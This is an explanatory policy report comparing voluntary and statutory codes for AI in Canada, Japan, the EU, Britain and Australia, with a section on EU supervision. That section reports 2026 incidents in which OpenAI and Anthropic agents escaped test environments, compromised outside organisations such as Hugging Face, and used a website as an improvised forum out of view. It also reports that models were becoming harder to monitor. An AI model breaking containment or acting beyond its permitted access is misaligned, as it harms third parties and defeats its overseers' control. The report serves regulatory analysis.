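Audits also go out of date even when the policy stays the same. Brundage and colleagues note that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding and treat the finding as expired when an assumption no longer holds. A company might have a thorough review of its management once a year, a shorter one after each major release or serious incident, and automated monitoring in between.

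### The case for giving regulators their own access

Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, argued in November 2026 that company policies and assurances are not enough to show whether safeguards work. Telecompaper's *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms* reports that she wants regulators to have stronger technical skills and powers to examine for themselves how digital platforms and AI systems operate. Anthropic's record supports her argument, although a regulator has an obvious interest in asking for more powers. The public learned about the missing biological filters because Anthropic disclosed them, and METR saw the withheld monitoring examples because Anthropic agreed to share them. A less cooperative company could have kept both to itself. The EU's AI Office already has legal powers to demand information.

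Besides access, a regulator needs a way to tell what counts as a failure. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra, who works at METR, would rather have outside investigators generate new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the risk and the investigators. Apollo Research wants companies to make specific claims that assessors can test. Apollo's approach suits a code better, because a regulator has to decide whether a company met a particular requirement. But the European code lets each company set its own limit on the level of risk, and Cotra's kind of evidence would probably have to come first there.

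## What legal weight a code carries

When a company fails to follow a code, the legal consequences depend mostly on the statute behind it. Canada's 2023 code for generative AI has no statute behind it, so it depends on companies keeping their commitments. Japan's newer code calls for companies to explain publicly where they depart from it. The EU's code helps companies show that they have met their duties under the AI Act. British law gives some codes more weight than the EU's code has.

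### Canada's code

The Canadian code took effect on 27 September 2023, the day the industry minister announced it. The Government of Canada said organisations were "encouraged to apply" the code's measures. Signatories to the text, published by the federal industry department (ISED, 2023), commit to working towards six outcomes: accountability, safety, fairness and equity, transparency, human oversight and monitoring, and systems that work as intended and withstand attack.

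A signatory's role and who can use the system determine how many of the eighteen measures the signatory takes on. The developer of a system open to the public takes on sixteen, including red-teaming, a freely available way to detect the system's output, and a published description of the types of training data. A developer whose system is not public takes on twelve. An organisation that only manages the operation of a system takes on five or six, including watching for harmful uses and making sure that nobody mistakes the system for a person.

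Some of these are demanding promises, but the code sets no penalties and assigns nobody to check whether signatories keep them. Baldridge and Sandhu, in *Uncovering gaps in Canada's Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*, also criticise the lack of regular reporting to government on datasets and of a defined redress procedure. They found that the final text dropped two of the draft's requirements, for human oversight of a system in use and for a meaningful explanation of how the developer made it. It added others, including the red-teaming and a database of reported incidents.

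The code does not change existing law. A company that misuses personal information can face action under Canada's privacy statute whether or not it signed the code. A company that falsely advertised its compliance might also break ordinary rules against misleading claims, but those rules would enforce a safety promise only indirectly.

In March 2025, six organisations joined the 40 that had already signed Canada's voluntary code, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025). ISED's list of signatories still has 46 names. It includes Cohere and IBM, which build general-purpose models, along with BlackBerry, Mastercard, several research institutes and the body that regulates Quebec's estate agents. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic have not signed. None of the developers of ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama is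 on the list, although the OECD's *Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Responsible Development and Management* (2026) gives those systems as examples of what the code is meant for.

Baldridge and Sandhu expected the planned AI law in early 2024. MLT Aikins explains that after the bill died, Parliament could legislate only by introducing a new one. The government has since published a guide for organisations that manage AI systems, so it has not abandoned the code. But the code was meant as a stopgap until the law arrived, and it has outlasted the bill. The companies with the most widely used models never accepted the code.

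### Japan's comply-or-explain code

The Japanese government adopted a code on transparency and intellectual property for generative AI companies on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The code is not legally binding. It uses the "comply or explain" method from corporate governance, in which a company that accepts the code either follows each principle or publishes its reasons for not doing so.

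*Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, the provisional English translation of a code from Japan's Cabinet Office, contains three principles. Under the first, a company publishes an outline of its model, its training data and its measures to protect intellectual property. The second lets people who are taking or preparing to take legal action to protect their rights ask whether the training data included a particular web address. The third lets users ask much the same when they find something online that resembles what the system generated for them. None of the principles obliges a company to reveal trade secrets or sensitive security information.

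The code rules out some explanations. A company can't simply state that it has no system for answering requests, or point to terms of service that override a principle. It can say that disclosure is technically impossible if it gives reasons. But no official judges whether an explanation is good enough. Companies send a form to the Cabinet Office, which publishes a list of the companies with links to their statements but "will not review the content of these submissions". The drafters expect the market to reward companies that do well under the code.

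That leaves public criticism as the main sanction, but Japan's code asks people not to criticise a company immediately just because it has failed to disclose some of the listed items. The code is therefore only a little stronger than Canada's, whose signatories can ignore a measure without saying so. A signatory to Japan's code has undertaken to publish a reason and, as a general rule, to review its statement every year, so a creator who thinks the reason is poor at least has something specific to dispute.

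### Three ways to comply with the AI Act

The European code is backed by a statute, the AI Act. Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to document their models, inform businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties on systemic risk for the most advanced models. The paragraphs on codes in the two articles, 53(4) and 55(2), are almost identical. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has published a marked-up version of the Act with the July 2026 amendments.

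Under these paragraphs, a provider has three options:

- It can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance, until there is a harmonised standard.
- It can comply with a harmonised standard.
- It can show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Under the third option, the code is voluntary but the duties still apply, so a company that declines to sign has to persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate. Norwick, the invented company, could decline to sign the safety chapter and manage its risks with methods borrowed from the nuclear industry, but it would then have to explain why those methods worked for a language model. A signatory can skip that argument because the Commission has already assessed the code.

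A company that misses a commitment in the code does not automatically breach the Act. The commitment may go further than the Act requires, or the company may have met its duty in another way. But a signatory that promised to use outside evaluators and then used none would find it harder to argue that its risk assessment was adequate.

### Why following the code is not proof

Following the European code helps a company demonstrate compliance but does not legally prove it, and the Commission still decides each case on its facts. Signing the code carries even less weight than following it. The European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) describes a signature as a signal of the company's "intent to adhere", so the company still has to carry out what it signed.

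A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must start by assuming that a company following it has met the duties it covers, and anyone who disagrees has to show why. A code does not give this presumption, as recital 41 (part of the explanatory introduction) of the amending regulation of July 2026 explicitly confirms. The recital describes codes as having "limited legal effect".

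Norwick, for example, set its own limit for break-ins at half of all attempts. Even if it followed every step of the safety chapter, the AI Office could tell it that this limit was too high to satisfy Article 55. If a harmonised standard had set the same limit, Norwick could have cited it, and the Office would have needed evidence that meeting the standard was not enough in this case.

The Commission has said that it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the code, so a company that follows it closely probably faces less risk of enforcement than the Act's text alone suggests. But this is a policy, which the Commission could change more easily than legislators could change the Act.

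The European standards bodies have yet to publish a harmonised standard for general-purpose models, so for now no company can get the stronger protection.

### Adequacy, general validity and common rules

A company can rely only on an "approved" code, but the original Act was unclear about what approval meant. Article 56(6) contained two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code through an implementing act, a binding measure that fills in the detail of a law, and give the code "general validity" throughout the EU.

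Read literally, the word "approved" pointed to the second procedure. On that reading, a favourable assessment alone would not have let signatories rely on the code. The Commission disagreed. It and the Board published favourable assessments on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply.

The July 2026 amendment adopted the Commission's reading. Recital 41 confirms that providers should be able to rely on a code "assessed as adequate". The Commission now makes that assessment itself, but must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. It must also publish the result and keep monitoring whether the code achieves its aims. The assessment covers only the code, so it does not establish that any particular signatory complies.

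The amendment also removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity, a term the Act had never defined. It could have meant that the code became the only acceptable way to demonstrate compliance, even for companies that had refused to sign. Some online copies, including artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, still show the deleted sentence beside the new text, so a reader can easily think the Commission still has this power.

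The Commission can still impose common rules under Article 56(9), which would bind every provider they cover, whether or not it signed the code. Because a code was ready before the August 2025 deadline, the Commission can now do this only if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. That ground seems to have no deadline, and the duty to keep monitoring the code suggests that the Commission could still use it, though the wording is somewhat ambiguous. The amended Act gives the Commission a similar power over the code on marking AI-generated content and sets no date for using it.

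The threat of common rules is weaker now than it was during the drafting of the code. The Commission has told companies that the code is adequate, so it would first have to reverse that assessment before imposing common rules. It would also have to go through a procedure involving a committee of member states. It could not impose the rules merely because a large company had declined to sign an adequate code.

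### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign. By September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, plus xAI, which signed one chapter. The Commission's list includes no explanation for the lower number, which could reflect withdrawals, mergers or changes in what the companies do. The list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs. Cohere and IBM have signed both this code and Canada's.

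xAI's position is unusual. Article 56(7) lets companies without the most advanced models limit themselves to the parts of a code on Article 53, which means transparency and copyright. xAI did the reverse and signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act does not mention this possibility, but the Commission accepted the signature.

Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta had already refused in February, before the code was final, so the final wording cannot have been its only reason.

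The complaint about scope has some basis. The legal scholar Martin Ebers had made a similar objection to the third draft, and the drafters then removed one of the disputed measures, which concerned checking copyrighted data obtained from others. But Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reports that lawyers at the firm William Fry found another copyright measure had become stricter. An earlier draft called for reasonable efforts to avoid websites that infringe copyright, and the final text requires companies to exclude them. The best answer to Meta is that a company that thinks a measure exceeds the Act can decline the code and show that it meets the Act's narrower duty.

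Meta's complaint about uncertainty is weaker, because vague terms such as "adequate" and "state of the art" come from the Act and apply whether or not a company signs the code. A company that does not sign has to satisfy them with a method that the Commission has not assessed in advance. Still, the code offers less certainty than a harmonised standard would, and a company might reasonably decide that the protection is not worth making ten safety commitments.

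The choice to sign is free only if the consequences of refusing are not too severe. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the American government had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. The William Fry lawyers also questioned how voluntary the code was. They warned of a two-tier system in which signatories that fell short would get support during the first year, while companies outside the code faced immediate legal risk.

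The European Commission argues in its *General FAQ* (2025) that signatories earn more trust by being open about their measures. This is reasonable up to a point, because an official can check a company against a familiar text more quickly than against a method that nobody else uses. A company with its own method should therefore expect more questions. Treating the missing signature itself as a sign of guilt would be harder to defend, since the Act expressly offers another way to comply.

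### Two British designs

British law connects codes to duties in two other ways. An employer takes on more risk by departing from a workplace safety code, while a company benefits from following an online safety code.

Under section 16 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974*, the Health and Safety Executive can approve a code that it or somebody else has written. It must first consult other bodies and obtain a minister's consent. Failing to follow an approved code does not by itself make anyone liable, but in a criminal case it can shift the burden of proof to the employer under section 17.

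Suppose a statute requires employers to guard dangerous machines, and an approved code recommends a particular type of guard. A prosecutor would normally have to prove that the employer's guard was inadequate. If the employer used a different type, the prosecutor can prove that instead, and the employer then has to satisfy the court that its guard met the legal requirement. An employer with a better guard should still win, but will want good evidence.

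The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to issue codes for online services, including search engines and services on which users share content. Some codes cover terrorism and child sexual abuse. Under section 49, a provider that uses the measures a code recommends for a duty counts as complying with that duty. Mishcon de Reya's *Online safety* (2025) explains that providers can use other measures instead if they keep a record of them.

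The table shows what each British design would mean for a company like Norwick, though neither was made for developers of advanced AI models.

| Design | Norwick follows the document in full | Norwick uses a method of its own |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The Commission can still find that it broke the Act | It must show the Commission that the method is adequate |
| EU harmonised standard | The authorities presume that it met the duties covered, unless someone shows otherwise | It must rely on a code or show that the method is adequate |
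| British workplace code | A prosecutor can still try to prove a breach | If a prosecutor proves the departure, Norwick must show that it complied in another way |
| British online safety code | It counts as complying | It must meet the duty in another way and keep a record |

The designs differ most when a code has missed a risk. Suppose a new model develops a dangerous ability that the drafters did not foresee, and Norwick has followed every measure in the code. Under the Online Safety Act's design, Norwick would have complied with its duty, so the regulator would have to revise the code before it could demand more. Under the European design, the Commission could act at once, because the duty to reduce systemic risk applies whether or not the code mentions that ability.

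The Online Safety Act's approach gives companies a strong reason to follow a code, but it puts a heavy burden on the regulator to keep the code complete. That is a serious drawback for advanced AI, because new abilities can appear between versions of the code. The workplace design might suit the better-understood parts of the European safety chapter, such as the protection of model weights. A company that left its weights unencrypted would have to justify itself, which it could do by proving that it had invented something better. The design would work less well for the acceptable level of risk, because the chapter gives no figure that a company could depart from.

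All of these codes leave a company free to choose another method, unlike Australia's registered codes, which companies have to follow.

Britain is also preparing a code that deals directly with AI. According to the law firm Burges Salmon (2026), regulations in force since 12 May 2026 require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to write a code on AI and automated decision-making. The firm expected the code later in the year, and Arnold & Porter's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code* (2026) reported on 17 August that the ICO was still working on it. The code will cover the use of personal data and will matter both to companies that develop AI and to organisations that use it to make decisions.

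## How the European Union supervises companies under its code

The AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, test models and require changes. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can also fine companies that break the rules. The first test of these powers concerns AI agents that attacked outside organisations during testing by OpenAI and Anthropic.

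### From a request for information to a recall

Articles 91 to 93 of the Act give the Office powers that range from requesting information to taking a model off the market. A request can cover the documents that the Act requires a company to keep, and anything else the Office needs to judge whether the company complies. A company that ignores the deadline, or sends an incomplete or misleading answer, can be fined however good its safety measures are.

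If the documents are not enough to settle the question, the Office can evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts. It can demand access to the model through the interface that customers' software uses or by other technical means, including access to the source code. It can also evaluate one of the most advanced models to investigate a systemic risk, even when the company's documents are satisfactory.

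The Office can then require a company to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may talk to the company first. If the company offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the case.

Suppose Norwick, the invented company, reports that its hired testers got a harmful answer past its safeguards in one attempt out of fifty, and the Office doubts the figure. The Office asks for the test records and finds that each tester had only an hour. It appoints its own experts, who take two weeks and succeed in one attempt out of five. Norwick could offer to strengthen its filter and accept no new customers until an outside team had retested it, and the Commission could make that promise binding. If Norwick refused to act, the Office could require it to withdraw the model from the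 EU.

On 11 September 2026, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in connection with actual incidents that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs on the company's own servers, but a recall would achieve much less if thousands of people had already downloaded the model's weights.

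### The highest possible fine

The ceiling is 3 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Faisal (2026), in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*:

highest fine = the larger of (0.03 × turnover) and €15 million

| Worldwide turnover | 3 percent of turnover | Fixed amount | Highest possible fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €300 million | €15 million | €300 million |
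| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million | €15 million |

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount applies, so the ceiling is a larger share of turnover for smaller companies. It is 7.5 percent for the company with €200 million in turnover, while the larger company would lose about eleven days' revenue.

A large company might therefore fear a fine less than having to withdraw a model from the EU. If the company with €10 billion in turnover lost a tenth of its sales through a withdrawal, it would lose €1 billion a year, more than three times the highest fine.

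The Commission can set a fine below the maximum, and it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The company can then challenge the fine at the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### How signing changes supervision

The AI Office has the same powers over companies whether or not they signed the code. Signing mainly changes what information officials start with, because a signatory to the safety chapter has already sent the Office its safety framework and model reports. In its 2025 guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the Commission warns that companies outside the code may receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the Office will know less about how they comply.

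Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that by August 2026 the Office expected companies to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If that is accurate, officials are using the code to assess even companies that declined to sign it, although the Act requires those companies to meet only the duties in the Act itself.

Signing can also affect the size of a fine, because the Act requires the Commission to consider commitments that a company has made under a code. The Act doesn't specify whether those commitments should raise or lower the fine. A company that tried to keep its commitments but fell short would presumably get some credit, unlike one that signed and then ignored them.

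Signatories also belong to the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. Members discuss how to apply the code consistently and can comment on guidance the Office is preparing. The Taskforce cannot amend the code or decide whether a member has complied. It should help companies interpret vague terms in the same way, although it also gives them regular contact with their supervisor.

Civil society groups and businesses have seats on a different body, the AI Act Advisory Forum. At the Forum's second meeting, on 16 November, the Office reported on its enforcement work and members elected two co-chairs, one for non-commercial interests and one for commercial interests, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

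### Who does the work

The Office is small for the task. Shortly before it gained its new powers, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The chairs who drafted the code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have duties under the safety chapter. That would leave about three to eight of these officials for each company, if they had no other work. By comparison, METR, the non-profit evaluator, has six people working inside Anthropic alone.

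Officials can get outside help from the AI Act's Scientific Panel, whose 60 independent experts advise on how to evaluate models and alert the Office to systemic risks, as the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* explains. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, it can issue a "qualified alert", and the Office then has two weeks to decide whether to act, according to Stieffatre in *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The panel cannot make the Office act. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also supports the Commission, and Anthropic has offered it access to its Mythos model.

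The Office has also opened new sources of information. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful of these for checking compliance. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing.

The shortage of people matters most for testing. An official can read a model report in a few days, but checking its accuracy may take a specialist team several weeks. In July 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call for more evaluation capacity, especially in cybersecurity, which the Commission aimed to have in operation by 2027 (Virkkunen, *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). The Office therefore gained the legal right to test models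 some months before it expected to have this extra capacity.

### The 2026 incidents and what the companies reported

In July 2026, OpenAI's models left their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. It later found a fourth incident.

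On 11 September independent security researchers published evidence that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in an earlier episode in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

Accounts of what the companies told the AI Office are easy to confuse, because some describe formal incident reports and others describe documents the companies shared voluntarily.

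| Incident | Who made it public | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and RubyGems, May 2026 | Outside researchers, in September | None by 18 September |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI, in July | Yes, by 8 September |
| Anthropic and outside organisations | Anthropic, in July | Unclear |

On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the Commission had confirmed it had no formal report on the RubyGems incident. By then the Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI had also filed no report on an incident in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

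Euractiv and Herbosch agree that OpenAI notified the Office about Hugging Face. It had done so by 8 September, when a training company's blog discussed the report, but that date is too imprecise to show whether OpenAI met the code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to news reports, Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents, which may or may not have included a formal incident report.

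Herbosch argues that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but Hennis (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. A break-in at a platform for AI developers does not clearly fit any of the harms in the Act's definition of a serious incident, though it might qualify if it damaged property badly enough or exposed personal data. The code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches is easier to apply, and OpenAI had signed the code.

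Euractiv infers from the unreported cases that OpenAI may interpret the duty narrowly and report only its worst incidents. That is plausible but doesn't prove a breach, because, as Euractiv notes, the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. If the Act did not require a report on Hugging Face, it is hard to see how it could have required one on RubyGems, where OpenAI disputes that its agents did anything harmful.

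Even if OpenAI complied, a company still decides first whether its own incident is serious enough to report, and the Office often can't check that decision because it doesn't know about the incident. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the RubyGems case. The Commission had already urged developers in early September to take incident reporting seriously. In mid-September, OpenAI disclosed further cases of unexpected behaviour and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster.

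### The first requests for information

According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information". Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggested. Providers of the most advanced models received extra questions about their systemic-risk duties.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 providers, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). It asked about safety at the companies with the most advanced models. It also asked about copyright and transparency, and sent these questions especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the Office or had not published a summary of their training data.

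The safety questions Virkkunen described in October covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of. All three subjects appear in the code's safety chapter, so a signatory should have had much of the material ready.

Reports differ on when the Office first questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from both companies after the attacks, and later coverage also dates those requests to October. But Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel on 9 October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, a group that would normally include both companies. The most likely explanation is that they received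 the general questions in August and more specific ones later, though journalists may have learned only in October about letters the Office had sent in August.

Both companies had already given the Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This does not mean that the Office had found a breach. Until August, a company that gave an incomplete answer faced no penalty under the Act, and the Office could only ask again. If the formal replies are also insufficient, the Act allows the Office to evaluate the models itself.

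By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

The question about the number of incidents is sensible, because Anthropic missed an incident in its first search and OpenAI's RubyGems episode became public four months after it happened.

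### Does the Act cover a test before release?

The companies' strongest defence may be that the AI Act does not apply to the incidents. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Lawyers who spoke to the press in October pointed out that both companies' incidents happened during testing, and argued that the Act therefore did not cover them. On this view, the Act regulates products, and accidents during testing fall under other laws, such as those on computer crime and compensation.

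Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 best supports that position because it requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its release and use. A company can hardly assess the risks of development if its duty to do so begins only when development is over. Virkkunen has also said that companies must evaluate advanced models, and carefully assess their safeguards, before placing them on the EU market.

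The lawyers reasonably answer that a company breaks the Act when it releases a model it has not evaluated, even if the earlier testing is not regulated. This does not mean that an accident during a test is itself a breach, particularly if the company never releases the model.

The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. The Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it poorly fits agents that escaped onto other organisations' computers by accident.

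The exclusion covers only the period before release, so it would not apply if a company was testing a model that people in the EU could already use. Cornelißen notes that on 11 September the Commission declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU. Anthropic's Model 2, which the company uses internally and does not plan to release, would be a much harder case for the Commission.

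The code's safety chapter is clearer than the Act about development before release, because it applies to a model's whole life. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it. If the lawyers are right about the exclusion, the chapter goes further than the Act, and the Commission could not fine a signatory merely for breaking the part on development before release, because it enforces the Act and not the code. If the Commission is right about Article 55, the chapter only explains an existing duty.

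The Commission's interpretation seems better for a model that a company later sells in the EU, since the reference to development would otherwise have almost no effect. It is weaker for a model that the company never releases. Even then, the Office could ask whether the company uses the same test environments, monitoring and staff for the models it sells, because a weakness in those would also cast doubt on its risk assessments for those models.

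A company could also argue that a fine for the RubyGems or Hugging Face incident would be retroactive, because both happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. The Commission would have a safer case if it could show that a fault continued after that date, or that the company gave misleading answers to the requests it received afterwards.

### Where the cases stood in December 2026

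As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced formal proceedings, a decision or a fine against either company. It said in December that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies, although Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described it in October as "investigating" both companies. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

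Four months is not especially slow for a regulator that has just begun enforcing a new law, and a premature case that failed over the research exclusion could weaken the Office. Still, three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote to EU leaders with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell to call for further action. They asked the Commission to follow its requests with the rest of its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also argued that the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify them, for instance by checking test results and how much computing power a company uses.

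Removing a model from the market would be a poor remedy for these incidents. The agents escaped from internal tests, and a company that stopped selling a model in Europe could keep testing it in California with the same faulty set-up and the same risk to European organisations. A binding commitment on how OpenAI and Anthropic isolate and monitor models during tests would address the cause more directly. The Act allows the Commission to accept such a commitment if a company offers one during talks, but the companies might first want to know whether the Act covers internal tests.

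## What happens when a regulator rejects an industry code

The European Commission can replace an inadequate code with rules of its own, but has not done so. Australia's eSafety Commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, refused two industry drafts in 2023 and later used a similar power to replace them with two standards, one of which covers generative AI. In November 2026 the Australian Parliament passed a statute that will end the country's system of online safety codes and standards.

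### The steps in the Online Safety Act

Under section 141 of Australia's Online Safety Act 2021, the eSafety Commissioner asks associations representing part of the online industry to draft a code. She can register the draft under section 140 if she is satisfied that it provides "appropriate community safeguards" on matters of substantial relevance to the community. If the draft does not, she can write an industry standard under section 145, after consulting the public as section 148 requires. eSafety says the Act obliges it to ask industry for a code before it can write a standard.

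In practice, the regulator and industry negotiate over successive drafts. In April 2022, eSafety asked six associations for codes on the worst illegal material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist content. According to eSafety's *Summary of Reasons* (2023) on the code for apps and websites, the associations sent a first draft on 18 November 2022. eSafety replied with its concerns in February 2023, and the associations submitted a final version on 31 March. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks after the first draft, so the technology changed considerably during the negotiations.

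eSafety registered five of the eight codes in that round, refused two and put off its decision on one. A second round, on material harmful to children, produced nine codes in 2025.

| Industry draft | Commissioner's decision | What replaced or followed it | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines (illegal material) | Held back, June 2023 | A revised code, which she registered later in 2023 | Early 2024 |
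| Apps, websites and file storage (illegal material) | Refused, 31 May 2023 | A standard, June 2024 | December 2024 |
| Nine codes on material harmful to children | Registered, June and September 2025 | A statutory duty of care, from late 2027 | December 2025 and March 2026 |

Codes and standards both bind companies, but Parliament can strike down only standards. Rules that industry writes for itself therefore face less democratic scrutiny than those written by a public official. The associations behind the codes represent companies such as Google and Microsoft. In 2025, the new search engine code required companies to check the ages of people with accounts. Senators could not vote the code down, so that August they referred its implementation to a committee.

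### The search engine code

Microsoft's and Google's plans for generative AI had made the draft search engine code out of date before eSafety could decide on it. A search engine with a generative tool might create abuse material as well as lead people to material that already exists. Inman Grant was particularly concerned about AI-generated child abuse images and extremist propaganda. She gave the associations four weeks to submit a new version.

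The revised code requires companies to reduce the risk that search results contain material such as child abuse images. They must also take steps to stop people using the built-in AI tools to make "synthetic" versions of such material, as eSafety explains. Inman Grant praised the companies for their cooperation.

This was an easy case because the regulator could name the measure the draft lacked, and the companies were willing to add it. They had also just seen her reject two other drafts, which probably made a quick revision more attractive.

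### Why eSafety refused the code for apps and websites

eSafety rejected the other drafts over a disagreement that a few more weeks would not have settled. The code for "designated internet services" covered most apps and websites, and file and photo storage such as iCloud, Google Drive and OneDrive. eSafety's main objections concerned storage, and its summary of reasons mentions deepfakes only as an emerging risk.

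eSafety found three faults. The draft did not require storage services to detect and remove child abuse and terrorist material that specialist organisations had already identified. It did not require them to invest in ways of deterring people from storing such material, including new images that nobody had yet identified. And a storage service that considered itself unable to review users' files did not have to enforce its own rules against them. eSafety worried that companies would treat the way they had built their services as a fixed limit, even where they could feasibly change the design.

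The associations said they could not agree to compulsory detection because of "privacy concerns and key differences in service offerings". eSafety replied that widely available tools can find known abuse material without anyone looking at a user's files. These tools turn an image into a short code called a hash and compare it with a list of hashes of known abuse images. Several large storage services already used them.

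Hash matching is a good answer to the fear that staff will read private files, but it doesn't remove the privacy objection. A storage service still has to scan every user's files to find the few users who are breaking the law, and users have to trust that the list of hashes contains only what it is supposed to. Hash matching is also harder to reconcile with end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from seeing what it stores.

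eSafety dealt with some of this in the standard. After consulting on a draft from November 2023, it added an explicit statement that companies do not have to break or weaken encryption, according to eSafety. A company can also do without a detection tool that is not technically feasible or reasonably practicable. It must then take "appropriate alternative action", and eSafety can demand that it describe and justify what it did. The standard does not prescribe any particular technology.

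Refusing the draft caused a year's delay. The five codes that Inman Grant registered in June 2023 applied from that December, but the standard applied only from December 2024. The refusal also led to binding rules on generative AI in Australia, which eSafety had not been asking for at the time.

### What the standard requires of generative AI services

eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024) applies its strictest AI rules to "high impact" generative AI services, meaning those that people could use to generate material that Australia's classification system would treat as explicit pornography or refuse to classify. A service is exempt from this category if its controls make that risk "immaterial". The standard gives no figure for "immaterial", so a company has to make the first judgement about its own controls.

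Section 22(3) requires the provider of a high impact service to:

- prevent the service from generating child sexual exploitation material or material that promotes terrorism
- regularly test its models for that risk, and promptly adjust them afterwards
- make the model's output distinguishable as AI-generated, for instance with embedded marks
- automatically detect child sexual abuse material in training data, prompts and outputs, and act on it
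- warn Australians who look for such images that doing so may be a crime, and direct people who use associated search terms to places where they can report it or get help

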